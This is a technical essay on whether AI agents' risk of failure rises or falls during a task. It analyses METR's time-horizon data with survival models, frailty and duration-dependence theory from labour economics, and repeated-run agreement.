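Slips on very short tasks have a similar effect. People answered the single-step questions correctly in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, which is about one failure in 20. A constant hazard with a half-life of 1.5 hours predicts about one failure in 800 on a ten-second question. A Weibull curve through 95% success at ten seconds and 50% at 1.5 hours has a κ of 0.41, close to Hamilton's value. If his human data include these questions, they would pull κ down regardless of how well people correct errors, because a single-step question gives them little chance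 to do so. The comparison also mixes two groups of people, since METR's own employees answered the single-step questions and outside contractors attempted the longer tasks.

Differences in ability between people would have to be very large to explain the whole gap in κ between people and agents. Suppose that every attempt has a constant hazard and that hazards vary log-normally. The agents' κ of 0.6 then requires a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 on the natural-log scale, and the people's κ of 0.37 requires roughly 3. If tasks vary as much for people as for agents, the differences between people would need a standard deviation of about 2.5. Someone one standard deviation weaker than the typical person would then face about twelve times the hazard.

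That seems too much to attribute to general ability among professionals with several years' experience, but it is more plausible if some of them did not know the field or stopped trying. Contractors working on issues from METR's own software took five to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. This is a difference in speed, not risk of failure, but it shows how much familiarity with the material can matter.

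One bias would instead raise the measured human κ. Because METR leaves out failed attempts, it probably records too short a time for long tasks that most people failed. The human curve then falls faster than it should, so people's true κ could be lower than 0.37.

The data support the idea that mixing partly explains the low human κ, but they do not show how much of the gap it explains. We could better judge whether people really correct their errors more than agents do by fitting a separate ability for each person and separating people who gave up from those who submitted a wrong answer.

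## Can the success curve alone tell the two explanations apart?

If METR had unlimited independent tasks at every length and knew their human times exactly, its success curves would determine the pooled hazard. They would still not determine the within-task hazard, because falling, constant and rising within-task hazards can all produce the same curve. Statisticians would therefore say that the curves do not identify the within-task hazard.

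### Curves that constant hazards can produce

If every task has its own constant hazard λ, the success curve is an average of exponential curves e^(−λt). Each exponential curve falls more and more slowly, so its first derivative is negative and its second is positive, and the signs of its higher derivatives keep alternating. Averaging the curves doesn't change these signs. Mathematicians call a positive function with this pattern completely monotone.

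In 1928 Sergei Bernstein proved the converse, that every completely monotone function that starts at 1 is an average of exponential curves for some distribution of λ. The signs of a success curve's derivatives are therefore enough to tell whether constant hazards could have produced it, even without knowing which tasks are easy and which are hard.

Zhao applies this test to the two curves that analysts have fitted to METR's data. Weibull curves with κ of 1 or less and log-logistic curves with β of 1 or less are completely monotone. The proof starts from e^(−u) and 1/(1 + u), which are both completely monotone. Replacing u with t raised to a power of at most 1 preserves this property and turns the first function into the Weibull curve and the second into the log-logistic. A log-logistic curve with β above 1 fails the test because its hazard rises at first, and the pooled hazard of a mixture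 of constant hazards can never rise.

We can write down the mixture of constant-hazard tasks that would produce a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5, about the value implied by METR's uncorrected horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. If the 50% horizon is two hours, half of the tasks have a hazard below 0.26 per hour. The easiest tenth have hazards below 0.04 per hour, which gives the agent a half-life of more than 15 hours. The hardest tenth have hazards above 7.6 per hour, which gives it a half-life of less than six minutes. This spread is very wide, but GPT-5's all-or-nothing results near its own horizon suggest that tasks that take humans the same time do differ widely in difficulty for agents.

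Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied a great deal in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to one run per task had a κ of 0.532, below the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton gives for leading models. An analyst who took that κ to describe each task would wrongly conclude that the hazard within a task fell by 28% with each doubling of elapsed time. The simulation shows that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a κ this low, but it doesn't show that mixing did so in METR's data, because Zhao chose how much difficulty varied.

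### A lower limit on the within-task shape

The within-task hazard need not be constant either. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's frailty, s sets the time scale, and k is the within-task shape. The success curve is the average of p over all tasks. Two distributions of frailty show what averaging can do to the shape.

The first is the exponential distribution, for which the average of e^(−Zu) is 1/(1 + u). Setting u = (t/s)^k gives the success curve 1/(1 + (t/s)^k). A Weibull hazard within each task therefore produces METR's log-logistic curve, with slope k.

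The second is the positive stable distribution, which has a very long tail of extremely hard tasks. Its index α is between 0 and 1, and the average of e^(−Zu) is e^(−u^α). If each task has a Weibull shape of k, the success curve across tasks is also Weibull, with κ = αk. When α is 0.6, a constant hazard within each task (k = 1) gives a κ of 0.6. The same κ could equally come from a hazard that rises in proportion to elapsed time (k = 2) if α is 0.3, or from a slightly falling hazard (k = 0.8) if α is 0.75.

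Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from a within-task shape k if and only if k is at least β. For a Weibull curve, the lower limit is κ. There is a lower limit because differences between tasks can make the pooled hazard fall faster than the hazards within tasks, but never more slowly. There is no upper limit because larger differences between tasks can always offset a steeper rise within them.

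The table shows three versions of the model that all produce the log-logistic curve used earlier, with β = 0.8 and a two-hour horizon.

| Within-task shape k | Change in a task's hazard when elapsed time doubles | Two-hour tasks with over 90% chance of success | Two-hour tasks with under 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | None | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | Doubles | 33% | 36% |

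If the risk of failure rises more steeply within each task, the tasks must differ more from one another to produce the same success curve. The curve averages over those differences, so we can't measure them from the curve alone, but running each task a second time gives some information about them.

Econometricians have found the same one-sided bias in other survival data. Ridder and Verbakel show in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model* that leaving out variables that affect the hazard makes the estimated hazard look "less increasing or more decreasing" than it really is. Fitting a single curve to all of METR's tasks leaves out one such variable, the tasks' difficulty.

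The lower limit does restrict how quickly an agent's hazard can fall within a task. If κ is 0.6, the hazard can fall by at most 24% with each doubling of elapsed time. Under a Weibull curve, the decline could be that steep only if all tasks of the same length were equally hard, which METR's repeated runs contradict. So if the model holds and the hazard within tasks does fall, it falls more slowly than a direct reading of Hamilton's fits suggests.

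But the limit holds only if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and the start of a long task is as hard as a short task (the prefix assumption). If long tasks are harder from the first minute, success falls more steeply with task length than the hazard within tasks alone would cause, and the true k could be below β or κ.

### A quick check with two published horizons

The lower limit for an agent can be calculated from its 50% and 80% horizons, because under METR's formula the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon equals 4^(−1/β). A ratio above 1/4 means the slope β is above 1, which in Zhao's model implies a rising within-task hazard. At exactly 1/4, where β is 1, the hazard could be constant or rising. Below 1/4, it could be falling, constant or rising.

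Zhao's fits to METR's two data releases give the following results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Agent and release | 50% horizon | Slope β | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Within-task shapes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, older release | 121 minutes | 1.11 | 0.29 | 1.11 or more: rising only |
| GPT-5, newer release | 241 minutes | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.79 or more: any direction |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer release | 664 minutes | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.61 or more: any direction |

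GPT-5 passes the test for a rising hazard in one release but not in the other. The releases share 155 tasks and differ in the rest. OpenAI's o3 changes in the same way, with a slope of 1.07 in the older data and 0.90 in the newer. A different selection of tasks can therefore be enough to change the answer. Zhao gives no margins of error for the slopes, so a ratio of 0.29 may not differ meaningfully from 0.25.

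The threshold of 1/4 also depends on METR's formula. Ord worked out that a constant hazard gives a ratio of about 1/3 if all tasks are equally hard. A log-logistic curve with that ratio would have a slope well above 1, so the check would wrongly indicate a rising hazard. For GPT-5 in the older release, a Weibull curve through the same two horizons has a κ of about 0.91, which is consistent with a constant or even a slightly falling hazard.

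A stricter version of the check works for a success curve of any shape. If no task's hazard rises and the mix of tasks is the same at every length, the pooled hazard can't rise either. The hazard accumulated by the 80% horizon is 32% of the hazard accumulated by the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5). If the pooled hazard never rises, that first 32% accumulates in at most 32% of the time, so the 80% horizon is at most 0.32 times the 50% horizon. A higher ratio would be evidence of a rising hazard, but GPT-5's ratio is only 0.29.

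METR did not design its 80% horizons for this purpose. In its January note, it calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". A more flexible curve would separate the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon better, but METR says in the same note that it has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. The ratios published before METR's March correction are also too low.

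### How economists separated the two

Labor economists faced the same problem with unemployment. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. Long unemployment may itself reduce people's chances, for instance by putting employers off, or the people who find jobs easily may leave unemployment first.

In 1979, the economist Tony Lancaster proposed a model that multiplies a baseline hazard that changes with time by the effect of a person's observed characteristics and by an unobserved frailty. According to *A Simple GMM Estimator for the Semiparametric Mixed Proportional Hazard Model* (Bijwaard, Ridder and Woutersen, 2013), Lancaster at first thought the data could not separate duration dependence from frailty, because he had found a distribution of unemployment spells that fitted both a model with duration dependence but no frailty and a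 model with frailty but no duration dependence.

Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that the two explanations can be separated if the hazard also depends on something observed. Suppose a training program doubles everyone's chance of finding a job in any given month. If people are otherwise alike, trained people will always have twice the hazard of untrained people. If people differ, the most employable find jobs first, and this happens faster in the trained group, so the trained people still looking soon become less employable on average than the untrained people still looking. The ratio of the two hazards therefore falls over time. With a gamma frailty of variance 1 and an initial hazard of 0.1 per month for untrained people, the trained group's hazard is twice as high at the start but only 1.33 times as high after ten months. We can use the fall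 in the ratio to work out how much people differ, then remove the effect of those differences from the overall hazard to find the duration dependence.

The argument works only if the program's effect is proportional, meaning that it multiplies the hazard by the same factor for everyone at every time. Who gets trained must also be independent of frailty. If the program took only people who were already easy to employ, the comparison would mix the effect of the training with the effect of their being easier to employ.

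Elbers and Ridder also had to assume that the average frailty is finite. Without this assumption, two different explanations can fit the same data. If frailty is positive stable with an index of 0.6, a program that doubles every person's hazard makes the group's hazard 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as high at all times. The data would look exactly as if people were all alike and the program raised their hazard by 52%. Assuming a finite average rules this case out because a positive stable frailty has an infinite average. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, replaced the assumption with a condition on how quickly the tail of the frailty distribution shrinks. They also gave conditions under which some specific formulas for the hazard need no observed variable.

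That last approach could be applied to METR's data by assuming a finite average frailty. In Zhao's model, a log-logistic curve with slope β can then come only from a within-task shape of β, so the lower limit on k becomes its exact value. Claude Opus 4.6 would have a k of 0.61 and a falling hazard. For a Weibull curve, however, the same assumption implies that k = κ and that all tasks of a given length are equally hard, which is plainly false for agents.

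The average frailty depends on tasks so hard that the agent fails them almost at once, and success rates at ordinary lengths provide almost no information about those tasks. In the mixture behind the Weibull curve with κ = 0.5, the average hazard is infinite. Capping every hazard at one failure per second would make the average finite and keep each hazard constant, but it would change the predicted success rate on tasks of ten seconds or longer by less than one in a million. No realistic amount of data could detect such a change, so assuming that the average is finite can't settle whether agents' hazards fall.

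Economists have faced this difficulty in practice. Bijwaard and colleagues explain that some estimators rely entirely on spells (times until an event) close to zero length. They also explain that with a Weibull baseline hazard, the error can shrink no faster than the 2/5 power of the sample size. At that rate, halving the error takes nearly six times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary problem. They conclude that separating heterogeneity (differences between cases) from duration dependence (risk that changes over time) appears sound in theory but seems to require very large samples in practice.

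Ridder and Woutersen (2003), in *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, avoided the slow convergence by assuming that the baseline hazard is neither zero nor infinite at the start. Bijwaard and colleagues note that this also makes the finite-average assumption unnecessary. The Weibull baseline, which is the worst case for estimation, violates the new assumption unless its hazard is constant. For agents, the assumption seems more reasonable than a Weibull hazard that holds from the very first instant, but the method still needs an observed variable that affects the hazard proportionally and is independent of frailty.

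### Whether agent data contain such a variable

METR doesn't record when runs fail, but the method could work without those times by using a separate success curve for each group of runs. Finding a variable that defines suitable groups is harder.

The AI model itself is the obvious candidate, but nobody observes the factor by which a newer model cuts the hazard. METR gives different models largely the same tasks, so one could treat a newer model as an older one with its hazard cut by a fixed factor. Hamilton's results seem to fit this, since better models had longer time scales and much the same κ. But a doubling of the horizon could come from halving a constant hazard or from cutting a hazard with k = 2 to a quarter, and both would shift the curve to the right without changing its shape. Newer models also don't improve by the same factor on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of its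 runs on a task that Opus 4.5 always failed, a much larger improvement than the one in their overall horizons.

Task messiness is a weaker candidate. Kwa and colleagues' messiness ratings predict success beyond what task length predicts, but messy tasks may also be hard for other reasons, so the ratings may not be independent of frailty. Some kinds of messiness probably also affect how the hazard changes during a task. If mistakes are irreversible, for example, an agent can't lower its later risk by repairing them. Messiness of this kind would change k instead of multiplying the hazard by a fixed factor.

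An experimenter could do better by randomly giving some runs a handicap, such as a less capable set of tools. Randomization would make the handicap independent of task difficulty, but the experimenter would still have to assume that it multiplied the hazard by the same factor throughout every task. That assumption often fails even for people. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used two observations per individual to test Lancaster's multiplicative structure and rejected it in both labor-market data and data on price changes.

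So METR's existing data do not appear to contain a variable that would distinguish the two explanations for agents, as Elbers and Ridder's did for unemployment. Even if they did, METR's task suite would be a small sample for a method that can work poorly on far larger ones.

### Not shown, but not shown to be false

Ord and Hamilton could still be right that agents become less likely to fail as they work. If an agent's κ is 0.6, the curve is consistent with any k between 0.6 and 1, which would mean the hazard falls within a task, but also with any k above 1, which would mean it rises. Ord was persuaded by the result that κ is below 1 for every model. This is good evidence against all tasks having the same constant hazard, but differences between tasks would also produce it. Measuring the curve better would make κ more precise, but k could still be any value above it.

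Zhao credits two others with making this point informally. Pranay Mahendrakar's October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, argues that three apparently competing accounts describe different levels of the same data. In the first, an agent's hazard is constant, in the second, each step becomes less reliable as the task goes on, and the third fits METR's log-logistic curve. An agent could make more errors per step late in a task, as in the second account, while the pooled hazard in the success curve for a varied set of tasks still fell. A good fit to METR's curve would therefore not show that steps become more reliable, and the curve could still be right if they become less reliable.

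According to the paper's subtitle, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast of high reliability depends on it. The claim about the trend is convincing because the fitted curves barely differ near 50% success. At 99%, the kind of failure that remains matters. If a few very hard tasks cause most of the failures, an agent could reach 99% by avoiding those tasks, provided it can recognize them. If the risk of failure rises within every task, working in shorter stretches would help more.

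Zhao reports that Mahendrakar recommends estimating each task's success rate from repeated attempts, publishing the distribution of those rates, and making versions of realistic tasks at controlled lengths. The documentation for HorizonKit, a statistics package by Ranadhir Ghosh, similarly states that pooling or replication can restore identification but a better-fitting curve can't.

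## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

METR runs each agent several times on every task, and the success curve averages those runs. The individual results show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the curve alone does not. Suppose an agent passes half of its runs on two-hour tasks. If all two-hour tasks are equally hard, every run has a 50% chance of passing, and two runs of the same task have the same outcome no more often than runs of two different tasks. If the agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, two runs of the same task always have the same outcome.

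For a given success curve, the more tasks differ in difficulty, the higher the within-task shape k. Agreement between repeated runs of the same task reflects how much tasks differ, so it can be used to estimate k.

### Two short runs and one long run

In the earlier example, an agent has a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour on easy tasks and 2 per hour on hard ones, so it passes 82% of easy one-hour tasks and 14% of hard ones. If it attempts each task twice, both runs succeed on 67% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones, for an average of 34%. Single runs of two-hour tasks succeed at the same rates, because at a constant hazard one two-hour run carries the same risk as two one-hour runs.

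If the hazard rose during each task, one two-hour run would be riskier than two one-hour runs. The agent would then pass fewer than 34% of the two-hour tasks, and more than 34% if the hazard fell. Comparing its actual pass rate with that figure shows whether the hazard rises or falls, even though some tasks are ten times as risky as others.

Zhao derives the general rule from his formula for the chance of passing a task with frailty Z, p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k). If the runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is

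p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of passing, in one run, a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

where S is the single-run success curve and P₂ is the double-success rate, which people who evaluate agents also write as pass^2. For r runs that all succeed, r replaces the 2.

At the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve with slope β gives a double-success rate of 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). The table uses β = 0.8 and adds two extreme cases.

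| Tasks at the 50% horizon | Two runs both succeed | Four runs all succeed | Six runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| k = 0.8 (falling hazard) | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 36% | 25% | 19% |
| k = 2 (rising hazard) | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| Each always or never solved | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 25% in the first row could not occur with this success curve. In Zhao's model, equally hard tasks would produce a Weibull curve, so with a log-logistic curve and β = 0.8, both runs must succeed at least 33% of the time. The predictions for a constant hazard and for one proportional to elapsed time differ by only seven percentage points with two runs, but by 14 with six.

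The rule also gives the task length at which an agent passes both of two runs half the time. If the agent passes a single run half the time on two-hour tasks, that length is 50 minutes if k is 0.8, one hour if k is 1, and 85 minutes if k is 2. Zhao estimates k from the gap between the single-run and two-run lengths. He fits METR's curve to the single-run results and a second curve with the same slope to the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded, then measures how far apart the curves are. For example, an agent that passes three of six runs has three successful pairs out of 15, or 20%. Squaring its 50% pass rate would give 25%, but this method gives too high a figure on average because chance variation in a measured rate inflates its square.

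Inferring the direction of the hazard does not require the Weibull formula. The double-success rate at length t always equals the single-run rate at the length where a task has accumulated twice as much hazard. If the average hazard never rises during a task, that length is at least 2t. So a gap of less than a factor of two between the curves is evidence that the average hazard rises at some point, though not necessarily throughout.

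Economists use the same idea to study people who become unemployed more than once, since a person's employability carries over from one spell of unemployment to the next. *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* (Honoré, 1993) proved that several spells per person can separate frailty from duration dependence without the assumptions that single-spell studies need about the average or the tail of the frailty distribution. The result requires that the length of one spell not affect the hazard in the next. Agents meet this condition better than people do, because each run starts afresh from the same instructions.

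But METR's runs reveal less than spells of unemployment do. An economist can see that someone's first spell lasted three months and the second ten, while two runs of a two-hour task show only whether each one completed the task. Zhao proves that two such runs per task are enough to recover the full course of the hazard if the average frailty is finite, the same assumption that caused trouble with a single run. If the average is infinite, two runs still show the hazard's direction but may not be enough to recover its full course. Three runs are enough in either case.

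### How often METR's runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent got the same result on every run of a task. If success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, this would happen in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data it happens in 83%. The expected figure is already high because the data include weak agents on long tasks and strong agents on short ones, where the outcome is nearly certain. The 23-point gap comes from differences that human completion time does not capture.

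GPT-5's results on tasks near its own horizon are more informative about k, because task length doesn't help predict the outcome there. It passed every run on about a third of those tasks. With β = 0.8 and six runs per task, a k of 2 would produce that share, while a constant hazard would produce 19%. GPT-5's slope in METR's older data was steeper, at 1.11, which would put k nearer 3. This estimate of k is rough and comes from a small number of tasks.

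One of the alternative curves in METR's March note allowed runs of the same task to agree more than chance would predict, but it set the correlation between them at 0.1. In Zhao's model, a success curve with β = 0.8 implies a correlation of at least 0.33 at the 50% horizon, and 0.46 if the hazard is constant. METR had not tuned the 0.1 value and wanted to see how much the horizons would move, but that value left most of the agreement between runs unexplained.

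Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría's preprint *The reliability gap* (October 2026) uses METR's data to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs. Zhao reports that this four-run horizon is on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in METR's older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. An agent with a two-hour single-run horizon would therefore have a 50% chance of four straight successes on tasks of about 50 minutes. Merlet Echavarría presents the ratio as a gap in reliability and draws no conclusion about the hazard. In Zhao's model the ratio equals 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard (k = 1) would make the four-run horizon four times shorter. The measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6.

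### Comparing agents on the same task

A second way to measure a task's difficulty is to look at which agents can do it. Psychologists developed item-response models for exams in which every student answers the same questions. These models estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. The common two-parameter version also estimates each question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Such a model can show how widely difficulty varies among tasks in METR's data that take people equally long, if we treat agents as the students and tasks as the questions.

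Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model of this kind. He assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and that individual tasks scatter around that line. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for agents as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is over 20.

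Moss then drew two success curves for each agent. The typical curve shows the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, and the average curve shows the success rate over all tasks of that length. Both curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten, and by more for some agents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes on the typical curve and under one minute on the average curve. METR's figure is about 15 minutes.

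Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones can raise it. Sonnet has an 80% chance of success on a 21-minute task of average difficulty, so an easier task can add at most 20 percentage points. A 21-minute task that is two standard deviations harder than average is about as hard as one that takes more than seven hours, and Sonnet will almost certainly fail it.

The typical curve is more relevant to the hazard because it comes closer to describing a single task. METR's published horizons for Sonnet, 59 and 15 minutes, imply a Weibull shape of about 0.8. Replacing the 15 minutes with Moss's typical figure of 21 gives about 1.1, which is close to a constant hazard. The comparison is loose because the 59 minutes come from METR's model, not Moss's, but it suggests that differences between tasks could explain the flatness of this agent's curve.

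Moss also concluded, on weaker grounds, that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve is already close to the average curve, because the fit includes every run on every task of a given length, easy or hard. Moss conceded that METR's method does not give the typical curve. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that also averages over tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the experts' time estimates as differences in difficulty, which would make tasks of the same length look more varied than they are.

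*BRIDGE* (2026) fits a two-parameter model to several benchmarks at once. In it, as in Moss's model, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allow the relationship to curve, which is how they found the plateau between two and 30 minutes, and they let the scatter around the curve vary with task length. The shape of the relationship affects how human time converts into difficulty, but it doesn't show how widely tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

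Item-response models of this kind give each task one difficulty for all agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that this left some agreement between runs unexplained, so they added a correlation between one agent's runs on the same task. A single difficulty would describe neither agent well on the hidden-function problem, which Claude Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 usually passed. Repeated runs by one agent reflect both the difficulty that all agents share and the difficulty specific to that agent. Both count as frailty when the question is how that agent's hazard changes.

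### Estimates of the within-task shape

Zhao applied the double-success rule to both of METR's data releases, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. He estimated k separately for each agent and obtained 95% intervals by resampling whole families of similar tasks. The table shows his results, converted from 1/k to k, for the leading agents (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes).

| Agent | k, older release (95% interval) | k, newer release (95% interval) |
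|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.7) | |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.4 to 5.4) | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.5) |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 (2.1 to 8.5) | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.8) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.7 to 26) | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 (1.3 to 4.9) | 2.8 (1.8 to 4.8) |
| Claude Opus 4 | | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 2.1 (1.3 to 3.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.3) |
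| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | | 2.2 (1.01 to 5.0) |

Every estimate is above 1, the value for a constant hazard. The interval excludes 1 for all five leading agents in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. If these estimates describe how the hazard changes within a single task, agents become more likely to fail as they work, and the pooled hazard falls only because tasks differ so much in difficulty.

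These data don't support Ord's claim that hazard rates decline during a task. Zhao repeated the analysis with different weights and different subsets of tasks, for both weak and leading agents. In more than 600 combinations, no interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. The combinations all reuse the same runs, so they are far from 600 separate tests, and Zhao calls the result a failure to detect a falling hazard, not proof that there isn't one.

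If the model is right, the rate at which three runs all succeed should give a second estimate of k that matches the first. The two estimates differed significantly for only one of the ten leading agents in the newer release and none of the five in the older one.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for the 2027 ICLR machine-learning conference, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, who learned of it after posting the first version of his own paper, it uses the repeated runs to estimate how frailty is distributed without assuming a formula, and the corrected Weibull shapes are above 1. Both analyses use the same METR data, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on Zhao's particular method, but it adds no new evidence about agents. When Zhao tried the anonymous paper's method on simulated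 data for a separate experiment, it tended to overestimate k, and its intervals missed the true value in two of four trials.

The result is weakest for tasks with the most reliable human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timing, the intervals for all ten leading agents in the newer release included a constant hazard. In the older release, the intervals for three of five agents still excluded it. When he kept only tasks with expert-estimated times, the intervals for all six agents he could analyze in the newer release also included a constant hazard.

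Part of the change is that fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates themselves also move towards 1. Across the 20 agents in the newer release with enough data, including weak ones, the median k is about 1.5 on all tasks and about 1.3 on tasks that people timed. It is about 1.0 on tasks whose times experts estimated, although only 13 agents had enough of those. The estimated rise is therefore steeper in the combined data than in either part. This could happen if the two kinds of task have different success curves and their shares change with task length. Experts did estimate the times for many of the longest tasks. Zhao considers this and errors in the human times as possible causes, but has not established which is responsible.

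The estimates also rely on METR's formula for the success curve. When Zhao replaced the formula with only the assumption that success never increases with task length, every interval included a constant hazard and was too wide to indicate much about whether the hazard rises or falls.

### What could push the estimates up or down

The repeated-run method depends on five assumptions that cannot be fully checked with METR's data. The table shows how each could fail, using Zhao's worked examples converted to k. The examples illustrate the direction of each error, but not its size in METR's data.

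| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimated k | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of a task are independent | Runs launched together share a technical fault | Too high | A true k of 2 appears as 2.7 |
| The number of runs doesn't depend on how a task is going | Evaluators rerun tasks because of their results | Either direction | A true k of 1 appears as 0.87 or 0.58 |
| Human times are accurate | Timings scatter around the true length | Too low | k appears 5% to 10% lower |
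| Nobody removes tasks because of their results | A benchmark drops tasks that all agents or no agents solve | Usually too low | A true k of 1 appears as 0.59 |
| Difficulty is unrelated to length | The kinds of task change with length | Either direction | A true k of 2 appears as 1.4 or 3.1 |

Dependence between runs is the most obvious threat to the finding that k is above 1. If a server fails for an hour, all the runs in progress may fail together, and the task will look impossible. Zhao tested for this by grouping runs that started close together into batches and checking whether runs in the same batch agreed more often than runs from different batches. In the newer release, runs in the same batch would need an extra correlation of at least 0.26 to bring any leading agent's estimate down to a constant hazard. The measured value for the leading agents was −0.11, with an upper limit of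 0.07. In the older release, the interval for the leading agents ran from −0.43 to 0.82, which is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it.

Comparing only runs from different batches avoids bias from faults confined to one batch. All five leading agents in the older release still had a k significantly above 1. In the newer release, only five agents had enough runs to compare this way, and three of them had a k significantly above 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval for k widened to 0.95–3.6. A fault that lasts across batches would still bias these estimates.

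The choice of which tasks to rerun distorts the estimates when it depends on a task's difficulty and length in combination. In one of Zhao's examples, tasks the agent is likely to fail are more likely to enter the analysis, and in the other, tasks it is likely to pass are. Both make a constant hazard look like a falling one, but he doesn't show a general rule for the direction of the distortion. It could affect all his estimates, since a task needs at least two runs to be included.

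Whether errors in human times bias the estimate of k depends on the kind of error. If people's measured times scatter around a task's true length, the recorded lengths are more spread out than the true ones. This widens the distance between the single-run and double-success curves, which makes k look smaller. If the true lengths instead scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert assigns "about four hours" to a whole group of tasks, the error acts as another source of frailty and leaves the estimate of k unchanged.

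Zhao also applied METR's method of adding noise and extrapolating back to no noise. The leading agents' median k rose from 1.9 to 2.3 in the newer release and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the older one. This rise fits the first kind of error, which makes the original estimates too cautious. The second kind would produce the same rise, but in that case the correction goes too far. So in either case, errors in human times could hide a rising hazard but would not create one on their own.

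Removing tasks based on their results lowers k. Runs agree most on tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails, so dropping those tasks makes the remaining ones look more alike. Zhao kept them in for his main estimates. Benchmark designers who discard them as uninformative would lose much of the evidence about heterogeneity.

The assumption that difficulty is unrelated to length is the hardest to defend, because METR's longer tasks tend to be messier. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but tasks that are twice as long have twice the hazard per hour. The total hazard over a task then grows with the square of its length, and the repeated-run method gives a k of 2, about what Zhao finds for most leading agents in the newer release. The anonymous paper makes the same point and says that data of this kind cannot test the assumption. A k of 2 could therefore mean that risk rises as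 an agent works, or that long tasks are riskier from the start.

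## Is the start of a long task as easy as a short task?

Zhao's estimates of k describe what happens during a task only if the prefix assumption holds. Under this assumption, the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as the same work given as a separate two-hour task. Every survival analysis of METR's data needs this assumption, because it has to use results from two-hour tasks to estimate the share of runs still on course halfway through a four-hour task.

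Ord assumed that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task when he made the chance of success depend only on a task's total human time. Hamilton's Weibull fits rely on the same assumption. Running each task several times shows how much tasks of the same length differ, but the assumption is still needed because each task is only run at one length.

Zhao distinguishes a strict and a looser version of the assumption. Under the strict version, lengthening a task doesn't change the agent's chance of getting through its early steps, and this holds for every task. Under the looser version, some tasks may start harder and others easier, as long as the overall spread of chances is the same at every length. The looser version is enough to justify reading a success curve as a survival curve.

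### Why whole-task results rarely expose a failure

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 30% of 48-step tasks. It might get the first 24 steps right in 80% of its runs on the longer tasks, then finish 37.5% of those runs. Or the longer tasks might be harder from the beginning, so that only 50% of runs are right at step 24, and 60% of those finish. The prefix assumption holds only in the first case, but the completion rate on 48-step tasks is 30% in both.

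Zhao proves that this is a general problem. If no task's success rate rises when the task gets longer, we can draw a single falling curve through each task's success rates at the different lengths and treat each short version as the opening of the longer ones. This gives a "twin" of the true model that satisfies the prefix assumption by construction and exactly reproduces the whole-task results, including those from any number of repeated runs. Every statistic computed from those results, including Zhao's own estimate of k, therefore has the same distribution under the twin as under the true model. So we can't tell from these results that the assumption is false, even if the twin is unrealistic.

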